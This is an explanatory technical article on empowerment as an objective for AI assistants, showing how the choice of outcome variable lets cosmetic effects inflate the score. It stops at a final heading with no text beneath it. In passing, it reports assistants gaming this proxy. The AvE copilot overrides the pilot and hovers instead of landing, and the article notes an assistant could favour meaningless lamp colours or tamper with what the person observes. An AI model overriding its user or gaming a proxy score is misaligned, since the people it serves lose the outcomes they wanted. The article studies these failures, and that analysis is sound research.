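# Which outcomes an empowerment measure counts, and how inconsequential effects can inflate it

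## Empowerment as a channel from a person's actions to outcomes

Empowerment measures how much an agent can change what happens next by choosing among its actions. It is measured in bits because its mathematics comes from communication theory. The agent's actions are the message sent, the world is the channel, and some later state of the world is the signal received. The more reliably an observer could tell from that state which actions the agent took, the more empowered the agent is.

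In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) developed the measure for animals and robots. They wanted a single quantity that any organism could try to increase when it had no particular task. Existing candidates each suited one kind of creature, such as sugar concentration for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee, or money for a person. They argued that having more of any of these leaves more options open. Later researchers suggested that a machine might help a person by raising that person's empowerment, without first working out what the person wants. How well that works depends heavily on which outcomes the measure counts.

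### Bits of influence

The usual setting is a world that changes in steps. At each step, the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$. The measure depends on the world only through these transition probabilities. In a deterministic world, each probability is 0 or 1.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it:

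$$H(S') = -\sum_{s'} p(s') \log_2 p(s')$$

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin 1 bit, and four equally likely states 2 bits. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that disappears, on average, once you learn the action:

$$I(A; S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

Suppose a person has four buttons and presses each equally often. The number then depends on what the buttons do.

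| What the four buttons do | Uncertainty about the outcome | Uncertainty left once you know the button | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each leads reliably to its own state | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| All lead to the same state | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Each leads to one of four states at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Each leads to its own state or to the next one round, with equal chance | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

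In the third row, many things happen, but the person causes none of them, so the score is the same as in a world where nothing ever changes.

Mutual information also depends on how often the person uses each button. Someone who only ever presses the first one transmits 0 bits, even in the first row. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the best case over all ways of choosing the input:

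$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

The first channel has a capacity of 2 bits, regardless of the person's habits. The last has a capacity of 1 bit, which the person can reach by using only the first and third buttons, whose possible results never overlap.

### The 2005 definition

Empowerment is this capacity, applied to sequences of actions. Let $A_t^n$ be the sequence of $n$ actions that begins at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ the reading of the agent's sensor when the sequence is over. Then $n$-step empowerment is

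$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n; S_{t+n})$$

The agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and does not react to events along the way, so each sequence counts as one large action in the calculation. This "open-loop" version can understate control in a noisy world, where a real agent would correct its course. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, define a version in which the hypothetical agent can respond to events. They show that the two versions give the same result in a deterministic world.

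Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv end the channel at the agent's sensor because they needed a test for when two results are different, and they chose the agent's own perception. For example, turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right give the same result if you look only at which page is showing, but different results if you also feel your hands move. Their definition also allows any function of what happens downstream of the actions to replace the final sensor reading. That function is the outcome variable, $Y$. The formula works for every choice of $Y$, but it doesn't determine which one to use.

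In a deterministic world the formula reduces to counting. Once you know the action sequence you know the outcome, so $H(Y \mid A) = 0$ and only $H(Y)$ remains to maximise. Entropy is highest when all possible outcomes are equally likely. The agent can always arrange that: it picks one action sequence for each reachable outcome and chooses among those with equal probability. If there are $k$ reachable outcomes, the result is

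$$\mathcal{E} = \log_2 k$$

Empowerment counts action sequences that lead to the same outcome only once, even if they take different paths. In a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) calculate it for an agent on an endless square grid that can step in four directions or stay put and that senses its own position. The agent can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its empowerment is 2.32, 3.70 and 5.93 bits respectively. There are 3,125 five-step sequences, so nearly all of them are redundant. Walls reduce the number of reachable cells further. At a dead end in a maze, the agent can only stay or back out, so its one-step empowerment is 1 bit.

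Because of the logarithm, every doubling of the distinguishable outcomes adds exactly one bit, and it makes no difference which outcomes they are.

### Potential and effective empowerment

The maximisation in the definition describes what the agent could do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment: An Introduction*, stress that an empowerment-seeking agent does not follow the action distribution that achieves capacity. The agent calculates how much it could affect outcomes from each state, then moves to the state with the highest value. It may well prefer to stand near a cliff because jumping is an extra option, even if it never jumps.

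Other researchers use "empowerment" for the mutual information that an agent's actual behaviour produces. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this effective empowerment, as distinct from potential empowerment, and credits the distinction to earlier work by Capdepuy. In the paper's example, a hiker maximises potential empowerment by climbing to a mountain's peak, where every trail is available, and staying there. To maximise effective empowerment, the hiker keeps setting off down different trails.

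Potential empowerment is the 2005 quantity, now with a general outcome variable and measured from a particular state:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; Y \mid s)$$

For effective empowerment, the version that matters most for assistants comes from Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. With $\pi_H$ for the person's policy (the rule by which they choose actions) and $\pi_R$ for the assistant's, it is

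$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(A_t^H; S^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $S^+$ is the state some random number of steps later, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead that tends to be. The sum gives the assistant a reason to help now and also to lead the person towards states where their actions will matter later. The measure does not maximise over the person's actions, so it can be estimated from recordings of what people and the assistant actually did, without searching through behaviour that the person never shows.

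For a given channel, effective empowerment cannot exceed potential empowerment, and it can be much lower. If the four buttons lead to four different states but the person only alternates between two of the buttons, potential empowerment is 2 bits and effective empowerment is 1 bit.

A person who knows exactly what they want, and so always does the same thing in a given state, transmits no information through their actions in that state. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) call maximising the information in one's actions and pursuing a goal "opposite activities", because maximising information requires randomness, which pursuing a goal tends to remove. Such a person's actions count as transmitting information only if you average over people, or occasions, with different goals,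 because the action then varies and the outcome can vary with it.

### Turning the measure on a person

Salge, Glackin and Polani open their survey by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. They point out that people can answer without having a bottle in front of them or planning to open one. If options are worth having before you know what you will use them for, a machine that doesn't know this either might still be able to provide them.

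Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot not to harm people, but to follow them a robot would need to understand "harm", and even lawyers disagree about what that means. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, instead have the robot choose its actions to maintain the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the human's senses. In one simulation, a laser beam that is harmless to the robot bars the human's way. The human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and blocks it, so the robot prefers to do this even though nobody programmed it to clear a path. The preference appears only when the human is close enough to the beam to walk through, and positions right beside the human score badly because the robot is in the way there.

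The main rival approach infers the person's reward function, a numerical statement of what they want, from their behaviour and then helps to maximise it. Myers and colleagues object that people pursue their goals clumsily, change their minds, and sometimes do not know what their goals are, and that an assistant that optimises a slightly wrong reward can do real damage. Their own method makes one structural assumption, that the human's actions can be identified in the environment. They compare the assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions rather than picking the outcome.

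This is a reasonable case, but a robot that needs no model of the person's goals still needs a model of the person. Salge and Polani acknowledge that their robot must pick out the human in the scene, know what the human can do and perceive, and predict what follows. It also needs a time horizon. A robot that looks a few seconds ahead might stop someone from falling into a pit, but it would have to look decades ahead to count an environmental rule that restricts people today as a gain in their freedom. Salge and Polani offered the heuristic as a secondary consideration alongside the robot's main job, not as a complete account of how a robot should behave.

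### The parts of an assistant

An assistant of this kind has five parts, and the first is the human action, the input to the channel.

The second is the world, which here includes the assistant itself. If the assistant takes action $a_R$ with probability $\pi_R(a_R \mid s)$, then what the person faces is

$$p_{\pi_R}(s' \mid s, a_H) = \sum_{a_R} \pi_R(a_R \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)$$

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write the person's channel this way, which shows that the assistant influences it by changing what the person's actions lead to, without choosing those actions.

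The outcome variable $Y$ comes third. A designer may choose it by hand, as with the position sensor on the grid, or use the output of an encoder, a trained function that turns states or observations into vectors.

The fourth part is an estimator, which uses experience to estimate empowerment in bits. In a small world with known probabilities, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard procedure, computes the capacity directly. Larger worlds need an approximation. Myers and colleagues use contrastive estimation, which trains a network to distinguish real pairs of actions and outcomes from mismatched ones.

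The last part of the loop is the assistant's policy, which reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts to increase the estimated empowerment. No part of the loop represents what the person wants to happen.

### Differences that do not matter

Suppose the assistant can connect the four buttons from the earlier example in either of two ways. In the first, two buttons open the front door and two keep it shut, which gives two distinguishable outcomes, or 1 bit. In the second, the door stays shut and each button turns the hall lamp a different colour, which gives four distinguishable outcomes, or 2 bits. An assistant that maximises capacity will choose the second arrangement.

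If the person has no conceivable use for the lamp's colour, changing it is a cosmetic effect, which is a change that the outcome variable registers but that makes no difference to any goal the person might have. Whether an effect is cosmetic depends on which goals are considered, since a photographer or a stage designer might care a great deal about the colour. You therefore cannot identify cosmetic effects from the channel alone, because it contains only the probabilities of outcomes given actions. Swapping the labels "lamp turns red" and "door opens" throughout changes which name each probability is attached to but leaves the capacity the same.

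The founders of the field knew this and mostly treated it as a strength. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv recommend information theory because the measure does not depend on the task or on what the states mean. They also note that if an animal could produce a flash visible to its own eyes, selection for empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, whether or not the flash was useful. Salge and Polani report something similar for a second quantity in their paper, the capacity from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. As long as the robot responds consistently, it does not matter which response follows which action, so a robot that always turned left when waved to the right would score as well as one that obeyed.

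This may be harmless for an animal evolving its own senses, but it is a problem for an assistant, because capacity counts differences between outcomes without weighing them, and there are many more differences than things people want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an everyday example: people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. They also calculate that someone who might hold any one of $N$ goals needs at most $\log_2 N$ bits of the channel to pursue whichever it is, so 4 bits are enough for 16 possible goals. The upper limit on capacity, however, grows with every step the person takes, and with four buttons and ten presses it is already 20 bits. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham count goals instead of outcomes, measuring a person's power by combining how well they could attain each goal in a set of candidates.

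## Outcome variables chosen by hand: sensors, projections and the full state

Let $S$ be the full state of the world once the person's actions have run their course. To choose an outcome variable by hand, a designer picks a function $f$ and sets

$$Y = f(S)$$

The function might return the whole state, one coordinate of it, a camera image, or a label such as "door open".

### What the function does to the score

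Actions reach $Y$ only by way of $S$, so $Y$ cannot hold anything about the actions that $S$ lacks. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. To prove it, split the information that the actions share with $S$ and $Y$ together in two ways:

$$I(A; S, Y) = I(A; S) + I(A; Y \mid S) = I(A; Y) + I(A; S \mid Y)$$

Anyone who knows $S$ can work out $Y$, so $I(A; Y \mid S)$ is zero, which leaves

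$$I(A; S) = I(A; Y) + I(A; S \mid Y)$$

The last term is the information that $f$ discards, and it cannot be negative. Hence $I(A; Y) \le I(A; S)$ under any distribution of actions, including the person's actual behaviour, so the inequality holds for effective empowerment. It also holds for capacity, because $I(A; S)$ is at least as large as $I(A; Y)$ under the action distribution that maximises $I(A; Y)$, and the maximum of $I(A; S)$ is at least as large again.

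A coarser function therefore never raises the score. It leaves the score unchanged if the person's actions don't affect the relative odds of the states it merges. Renaming the outcomes one for one also leaves the score unchanged, because the renaming can be reversed and so the inequality holds in both directions. More generally, *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) proves that one variable's capacity can exceed another's by at most the uncertainty about the first that remains once the second is known, taking the largest value over all action distributions. If each variable determines the other, no uncertainty remains, so their capacities are equal.

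Adding a variable to the outcome never lowers the score, and usually raises it if the person controls the new variable. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, note that a designer can safely leave out whatever the agent cannot influence. This is true in the deterministic worlds they study, but it can fail when there is noise. Suppose a person controls a door with two buttons, a faulty relay randomly reverses the door's response half the time, and a light shows afterwards whether it did. An observer who sees only the door cannot tell which button the person pressed, so the score is 0 bits. If the outcome also includes the light, the observer can always tell, and the score is 1 bit, even though the person cannot influence the light and is no better at getting the door open.

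### A door and a lamp

Suppose a person has 16 actions, one for each way of setting a door to open or closed and a lamp to one of 8 colours. Only the door matters to the person. The world is deterministic, so capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes.

| Outcome variable | Distinct outcomes | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Full state: door and lamp | 16 | 4 bits |
| Full state, with the colours renamed | 16 | 4 bits |
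| Lamp only | 8 | 3 bits |
| Door, and whether the lamp is red | 4 | 2 bits |
| Door only | 2 | 1 bit |

If the door jams, the 16 actions reach only 8 states, and the full-state score drops to 3 bits. An assistant can restore the fourth bit either by freeing the door or by leaving it jammed and giving the lamp 8 more colours. The full-state score is the same for both changes. A score over the door alone rises only if the assistant frees the door, and a score over the lamp alone rises only if it adds the colours.

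The obvious remedy is to score the door alone. This works because the designer already knows that the door matters, but empowerment was attractive because it might help people without requiring such knowledge. The designer still needs to know less than a method that infers goals would, because they don't need to know whether the person wants the door open or shut. Listing what matters is easy for a house with two objects, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose assistant.

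### The agent's own sensors

The original definition ends the channel at the agent's own sensors, but in the earliest work the sensor covered the entire world state. As Salge, Glackin and Polani point out, empowerment therefore measured the agent's influence over the whole world. With a limited sensor, it measures influence over only the part of the world that the agent perceives.

In their earlier survey, Salge and colleagues map five-step empowerment on a grid with a box in the middle, for an agent that can or cannot push the box and can or cannot see it. If the agent can push the box but not see it, the map is flat, as though there were no box. If the agent can also see it, empowerment is higher near the box, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. This difference comes only from the sensor, since the agent can take the same actions in both cases. A fixed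 box lowers empowerment nearby by blocking the agent's way, whether or not the agent can see it. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) counts the unseen pushes as part of $H(A \mid S)$, the uncertainty about the actions that remains after reading the sensor.

A designer can exploit this by ignoring part of the sensor reading. The 2014 paper puts an agent in a three-dimensional block world inspired by Minecraft. The agent knows the world's starting state, but the score counts only the agent's location at the end of each action sequence. Rearranging blocks therefore raises the score only if it changes where the agent can go.

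Sensing more can also make the measure useless. If the agent's sensors record every action it has taken, each action sequence produces a different reading, and the score is the same everywhere, no matter how many walls surround the agent. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which all-knowing, all-powerful beings find no place better than any other.

Using histories as outcomes inflates the count in a similar way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take the whole trajectory of states as the outcome and describe this as the most generous choice. On the endless grid from the 2005 work, the five-step score was 5.93 bits with the final cell as the outcome. With the path as the outcome, the score rises to 11.61 bits because each sequence of moves produces a different path, even though the agent can reach no more cells than before.

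### Lenses and interfaces

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, calls the outcome function a "lens" and uses it to hide small-scale variables. His agent moves left or right around a ring of positions and has a damage bit, which noise can flip and the agent can repair. For most of his empowerment scores, the lens includes position and hides damage. Since a damaged agent may not last long, he tracks damage with a second test of whether any policy can keep the agent in safe states. When he removes the repair action from a world where actions have costs, no state passes that test. A designer could not detect this failure from the position score alone.

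Tsiokos says that his scores are relative to the lens and the time horizon, and that comparisons make sense only when both match. His results for two versions of the ring show why the horizon must match. The effect of a move depends on when the agent makes it in the first version but not in the second. Both versions score 1.05 bits over one step, but over two steps the first scores 1.66 bits and the second 1.12 bits.

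Csaky distinguishes between empowerment over the agent's observations, over the state of the world, and over the interface, meaning the conditions, such as line of sight or access permission, that determine what the agent can sense or do. With the sensor settings fixed, observation empowerment cannot exceed state empowerment. The two are equal only if the sensor gives a different reading for every state that the best use of the actions would reach.

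Separate scores help with diagnosis, but they do not determine which variables should count. One of Csaky's benchmarks lets an agent either inspect a hidden 4-bit variable on which its task depends or set an unrelated 8-bit variable. An agent that perfectly maximises ordinary empowerment sets the unrelated variable, so it has to guess among the hidden variable's 16 possible values and succeeds 6.2% of the time. An agent whose objective penalises control over variables that do not causally affect the task succeeds every time. To use this objective, someone has to specify which hidden distinctions the task requires, which Csaky calls a normative problem of task design.

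### Why continuous outcomes need a resolution

Counting 8 colours for the lamp already involved a choice of resolution. If a dial could instead set the hue anywhere between 0 and 360 degrees, and both the dial and the sensor were perfectly precise, every setting would give a different outcome and the capacity would be infinite. If the sensor resolved steps of 45 degrees, there would be 8 outcomes and the capacity would be 3 bits. With steps of 1 degree, there would be 360 outcomes and the capacity would be 8.5 bits.

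This problem also exists in computer simulations, where it is harder to see. A simulated world has no natural noise, and its numbers run to many decimal places, so almost every action sequence ends in a slightly different state. The empowerment score can then reach the logarithm of the number of sequences wherever the agent is, a result Salge and colleagues call meaningless.

Sorting outcomes into bins gives a finite number but introduces errors. In their survey's example, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and the designer rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5, the agent can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, but from 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1. The agent therefore appears more empowered at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere.

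The usual alternative is to assume noise. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) does this with a Monte Carlo method, which samples the results of each action and estimates how likely another action was to have produced them. The noise then works as a distance measure, because two results count as more different the less often noise causes one to be mistaken for the other. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) similarly interprets empowerment as a measure of how well an observer with imperfect sensors can tell control signals apart.

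Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, show that if the noise is small and equal everywhere, maximising capacity amounts to spreading the outcomes evenly over the set of reachable states, which makes empowerment the logarithm of that set's volume. Their algorithm uses only final positions and excludes trajectories that end in a collision. They multiplied a drone's navigation reward by this quantity and tested it on 100 simulated maps, where the most cautious setting raised the success rate from 82% to 99%. Position was a sensible outcome variable here because the aim was to avoid collisions.

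What the score means depends heavily on whether the noise is realistic. If the noise describes the limits of a person's eyesight, the score reflects what that person can see. But designers often add noise because the formula needs it. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, count the full final state and add a small amount of noise "to ensure finite channel capacity". With empowerment as its only objective, their simulated hopping robot recovers from a fall and settles in a crouch, which scores higher than standing straight. A robot's full state typically includes both positions and speeds, and the assumed noise determines how much a change in one counts relative to a change in the other.

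It also means that the earlier result about renaming no longer holds. Multiplying a coordinate by 10 without changing its noise can raise the score by up to 3.3 bits, though nothing in the world has changed. Designers who train an encoder to supply the coordinates also let the training set their scale.

### Sensor matrices and water-filling

Most work on continuous systems approximates the effect of the actions by a linear map $F$. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, state the choice of outcome explicitly, as a sensor matrix $C$ that selects components of the future state $X$:

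$$Y = CX = CFU + \text{constant}, \qquad \text{with noise added to } Y$$

Here $U$ is the sequence of actions. Its total power is limited to $P$, because unlimited power would overwhelm any noise. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the outcome is the full state.

A change of coordinates splits $CF$ into independent channels. Let $g_i$ be the strength with which actions drive channel $i$, relative to the noise in it. Then

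$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{P_1, P_2, \ldots} \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 (1 + g_i P_i), \qquad \sum_i P_i \le P$$

The solution is known as water-filling. Power goes first to the strongest channel, where each extra unit adds less than the one before. Once the return falls to that of the next-strongest channel, the two share the remaining power.

Weak channels may receive no power. Suppose the lamp has $g = 15$, a stiff door has $g = 0.5$, and $P = 1$. All the power goes to the lamp, and the score is 2 bits. If an assistant loosens the door until $g = 0.9$, the person can control it considerably better, but it still receives no power and the score stays at 2 bits. If the matrix selects only the door, the same help raises the score from 0.29 to 0.46 bits.

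The power limit can reverse the ranking of two situations. At $P = 1$, the situation just described, before the door is loosened, scores 2.00 bits, while one in which both channels have $g = 4$ scores 1.58. At $P = 100$ they score 7.13 and 7.65. Only the product of $g$ and $P$ enters the formula, so a designer who assumes a hundredth of the noise variance gets the same reversal. Salge and colleagues report a physical case in which a controller that maximises empowerment normally swings a pendulum up and balances it, but leaves it hanging if the motor is strong enough.

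### Whose senses end the channel

Suppose the person with the door and the lamp is in the next room, where they can hear the door but not see the lamp, and the assistant's camera points at the lamp. The person's actions carry 1 bit to their own senses and 3 bits to the assistant's camera. Neither sensor reading is a function of the other, so the data-processing inequality does not determine which carries more information. An assistant that scores its own camera image will work on the person's control of the lamp.

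If the channel ends at the person's senses, the measure leaves out effects the person cannot notice. Some of these are things they would care about if they knew, such as a slow gas leak or a missing backup of their files. The assistant could also raise the score by interfering with what the person observes.

Shah and colleagues study agents they call altruistic, which maximise another agent's empowerment as measured through that agent's own sensor. In one test, an elastic tendon linked two pendulums, and each sensor measured only its own pendulum's angle. With altruistic help, the left pendulum could swing upright over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which it could not do so alone. In another test, 99 members of a simulated flock maximised the empowerment of a single leader, whose sensor measured only its heading. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader ended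 up moving in the opposite direction to the rest of the flock. Because the measure counted only heading, it could rise even if the leader wanted to travel with the others.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that the human observes the whole state. This assumption is reasonable for a theorem, but people observe much less than the whole state of a building or a computer network.

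### AvE and the lander that would not land

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used empowerment to assist real people and were, to their knowledge, the first to do so successfully. Their assistant receives an ordinary reward plus a bonus for the human's empowerment, scaled by a coefficient $c_{\text{emp}}$.

Du and colleagues first tested their assistant in a simulated grid where heavy blocks trap a human. The assistant can move the blocks but does not know where the human wants to go. They estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of human and blocks. Over 100 random goals, they compared this assistant with one that infers the goal from the human's movements. The steps in the table exclude failed trials.

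| Assistant | Human trapped in a corner | Human trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
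| Maximises the spread of final states | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |

Goal inference was faster when its list of candidate goals was short and correct. It failed when the assistant put a block on the human's true goal. The human then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal.

The last row is a proxy that Du and colleagues devised because computing empowerment took too long for live use. It simulates random action sequences from the current state and takes the variance of the final states. This variance differs from capacity and can rank situations in the opposite order. If a craft can end at either of two points 10 metres apart, with equal chance, the variance is 25 and the empowerment is 1 bit. If it can end at any of the 11 whole-metre points from one to the other, again with equal chance, the variance is only 10 but the empowerment is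 3.46 bits. Random gusts of wind would raise the variance but lower empowerment. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes weak, uniform noise.

They used the proxy in Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's inputs but could not see the flags. The outcome variable was the craft's final position, over 10 random sequences from each state. Twenty people played 50 episodes with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the bonus, in balanced order. They landed successfully in 33% of episodes with the bonus and 17% without it ($p < 0.0001$). They also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their control over the craft higher with the bonus, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions, and some commented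 that the added stability reduced their control over the left and right thrusters.

Of four simulated pilots, the bonus most helped the one that pressed a wrong button 30% of the time, raising its landing rate from 8.5% to 30.7%. The bonus made practically no difference for a pilot that tended to repeat its last action (38.4% without it, 37.3% with it).

These gains are real, but they are weak evidence about empowerment in bits, because the bonus rewarded spread and both copilots also received an essential reward for landing at the right place. The best coefficient for the bonus in the simulations was 0.001, and Du and colleagues report that with too high a value the copilot overrides the pilot and hovers. They concede that an assistant which mainly optimises for empowerment can prevent the landing altogether. This is unsurprising given the choice of outcome variable, since a hovering craft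 can still reach many positions and one that has landed, as the player wanted, can reach almost none.

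## Learned encoders and the differences they keep

A designer can list the outcomes of a door and a lamp, or decide to count only a lander's position. Camera images and web pages are harder, because two of them almost never match exactly and nobody can list all the differences that matter. Researchers therefore train an encoder and measure the person's influence over the vectors it produces. The designer now chooses a training objective instead of an outcome variable, and the objective, the data and the encoder's size determine which differences the vectors keep.

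### How ESR estimates influence

The paper that defined effective empowerment for an assisted person, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, also describes a way to estimate it from images. Myers and colleagues call their method Empowerment via Successor Representations, or ESR. A successor representation describes which states are likely to follow the present one. ESR uses neural networks to produce three vectors of equal length:

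- $\phi(s, a_R, a_H)$ represents the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action.
- $\phi'(s, a_R)$ represents the same moment without the person's action.
- $\psi(g)$ represents a later state $g$.

The networks learn from a matching task. Training takes a batch of $N$ recorded moments, each paired with a state that really followed it some random number of steps later. Let $x_i$ be the vector for moment $i$ and $y_i$ the vector for its later state. The inner product $x_i^\top y_j$ scores how well moment $i$ fits later state $j$, and training raises

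$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \log \frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_i^\top y_j}} + \log \frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j^\top y_i}} \right]$$

The first term is the log-probability of picking the right later state for a given moment, and the second is the log-probability of picking the right moment for a given later state. This objective is a version of InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss. ESR applies it twice, once with $x$ vectors from $\phi$ and once with $x$ vectors from $\phi'$. The $y$ vectors come from $\psi$ both times.

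When training converges, the inner products equal log-ratios of probabilities, up to constants $C_1$ and $C_2$:

$$\phi(s, a_R, a_H)^\top \psi(g) = \log \frac{P(g \mid s, a_R, a_H)}{C_1\,P(g)}, \qquad \phi'(s, a_R)^\top \psi(g) = \log \frac{P(g \mid s, a_R)}{C_2\,P(g)}$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels $P(g)$, the overall frequency of the later state. The difference is the assistant's reward:

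$$r = \big(\phi(s, a_R, a_H) - \phi'(s, a_R)\big)^\top \psi(g) = \log \frac{P(g \mid s, a_R, a_H)}{P(g \mid s, a_R)} + \text{constant}$$

The reward is high if the later state was much more likely given what the person did than it would otherwise have been. Its average over many moments gives the mutual information between the person's action and the later state. The constant shifts every reward equally, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

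In the four-button example, suppose each button leads to its own state and the person presses each equally often. You would give the resulting state a probability of 1/4 without knowing the button, and 1 if you knew it. The ratio is 4, so the reward is 2 bits at every press. If all four buttons lead to the same state, both probabilities are 1 and the reward is 0.

Training alternates between the encoder and the assistant. In each round, the person and the assistant act together, the networks train on the matching task using the stored experience, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant's policy to earn more of $r$. The new policy helps produce the data that the networks train on in the next round, so the outcome variable keeps changing while the assistant learns.

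Including $a_R$ in the vectors helped considerably, especially in harder environments, although the definition of effective empowerment does not require it. An assistant that optimized only the person's influence at the current step did far worse than one that also counted future influence, with a discount factor of 0.9.

### Results in the gridworld and the kitchen

Myers and colleagues tested ESR on the grid of movable blocks from AvE, using 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks and averaging over 20 training runs. With 2 blocks, ESR and AvE ended with similar rewards, and AvE learned faster. With more blocks, ESR earned significantly more, while AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The methods that infer the human's goal or reward also failed on all but the easiest version.

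The second test was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The assistant received image-like observations, and the "human" was a network trained to imitate recorded players. The table gives the average reward and, where Myers and colleagues report it, the uncertainty across training runs.

| Kitchen layout | ESR | Infers the reward | AvE | Acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
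| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 69.26 |

ESR did best in every layout, but the other two trained assistants were weak. In Cramped Room, both did worse than random movement, so a large margin over them isn't very informative. Compared with random movement, ESR raised the reward by 21%, 40% and 32%.

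One episode in Coordination Ring shows the behavior the objective encourages. The human put an onion in an empty pot while another pot was nearly full. The ESR assistant waited, then added its own onion to the pot the human had chosen. An assistant trying to finish a dish as soon as possible might well have used the fuller pot.

Nobody has to define an onion or a pot for this to work, which is an advantage over the hand-built measures. Myers and colleagues also prove a theorem that links the objective to the human's reward under certain assumptions. But the assistant had no easy way in either experiment to create effects that the human had no use for.

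### What helps to identify the future

Suppose one later state in a training batch has the door open and the lamp green, and all 16 combinations are equally common. Knowing that the door is open rules out about half of the other candidates, while knowing that the lamp is green rules out about seven eighths. The colour is therefore more useful for the matching task, although the person cares only about the door.

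The log-ratios make this precise. At convergence, $\psi$ can give two later states the same vector only if

$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid s, a_R, a_H)}{P(g_1)} = \frac{P(g_2 \mid s, a_R, a_H)}{P(g_2)}$$

for every current state and every pair of actions. In other words, nothing about the present may shift the odds between the two. Random static on a camera image passes this test, so the encoder can drop it. A lamp whose colour depends on a switch fails, and so does a door, for exactly the same reason. The condition contains no term for what either is worth to anyone.

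The subtraction in the reward then removes some of what the encoder has kept. Suppose the current state predicts tomorrow's weather but the person cannot change it. The weather helps with the matching task, so $\psi$ represents it. But it affects $\phi$ and $\phi'$ equally and cancels in the difference. The difference keeps everything that the person's action helps to predict, so the score excludes events the person has no part in but still includes the cosmetic effects of the person's own actions.

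The size of a difference does not matter either, if the world is deterministic and the encoder is accurate enough. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that picks one of $K$ numbered behaviours at random. They point out that the mutual information between the behaviour's number and a later state equals $\gamma \log K$ whenever no two behaviours pass through the same state after the start. With 16 behaviours and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 3.96 bits, whether the paths are a millimetre apart or at opposite ends of a building.

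Their remedy is again noise, added to the actions so that nearby paths overlap. Their encoder also treats each behaviour's future as a cloud of fixed width in the space of vectors. Two futures then count as different to the extent that the encoder places them far apart relative to that width. But this distance is learned in training and need not correspond to metres or anything a person would notice. Other researchers had already tried constraining an encoder's distances directly.

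### Eight codes for sixteen states

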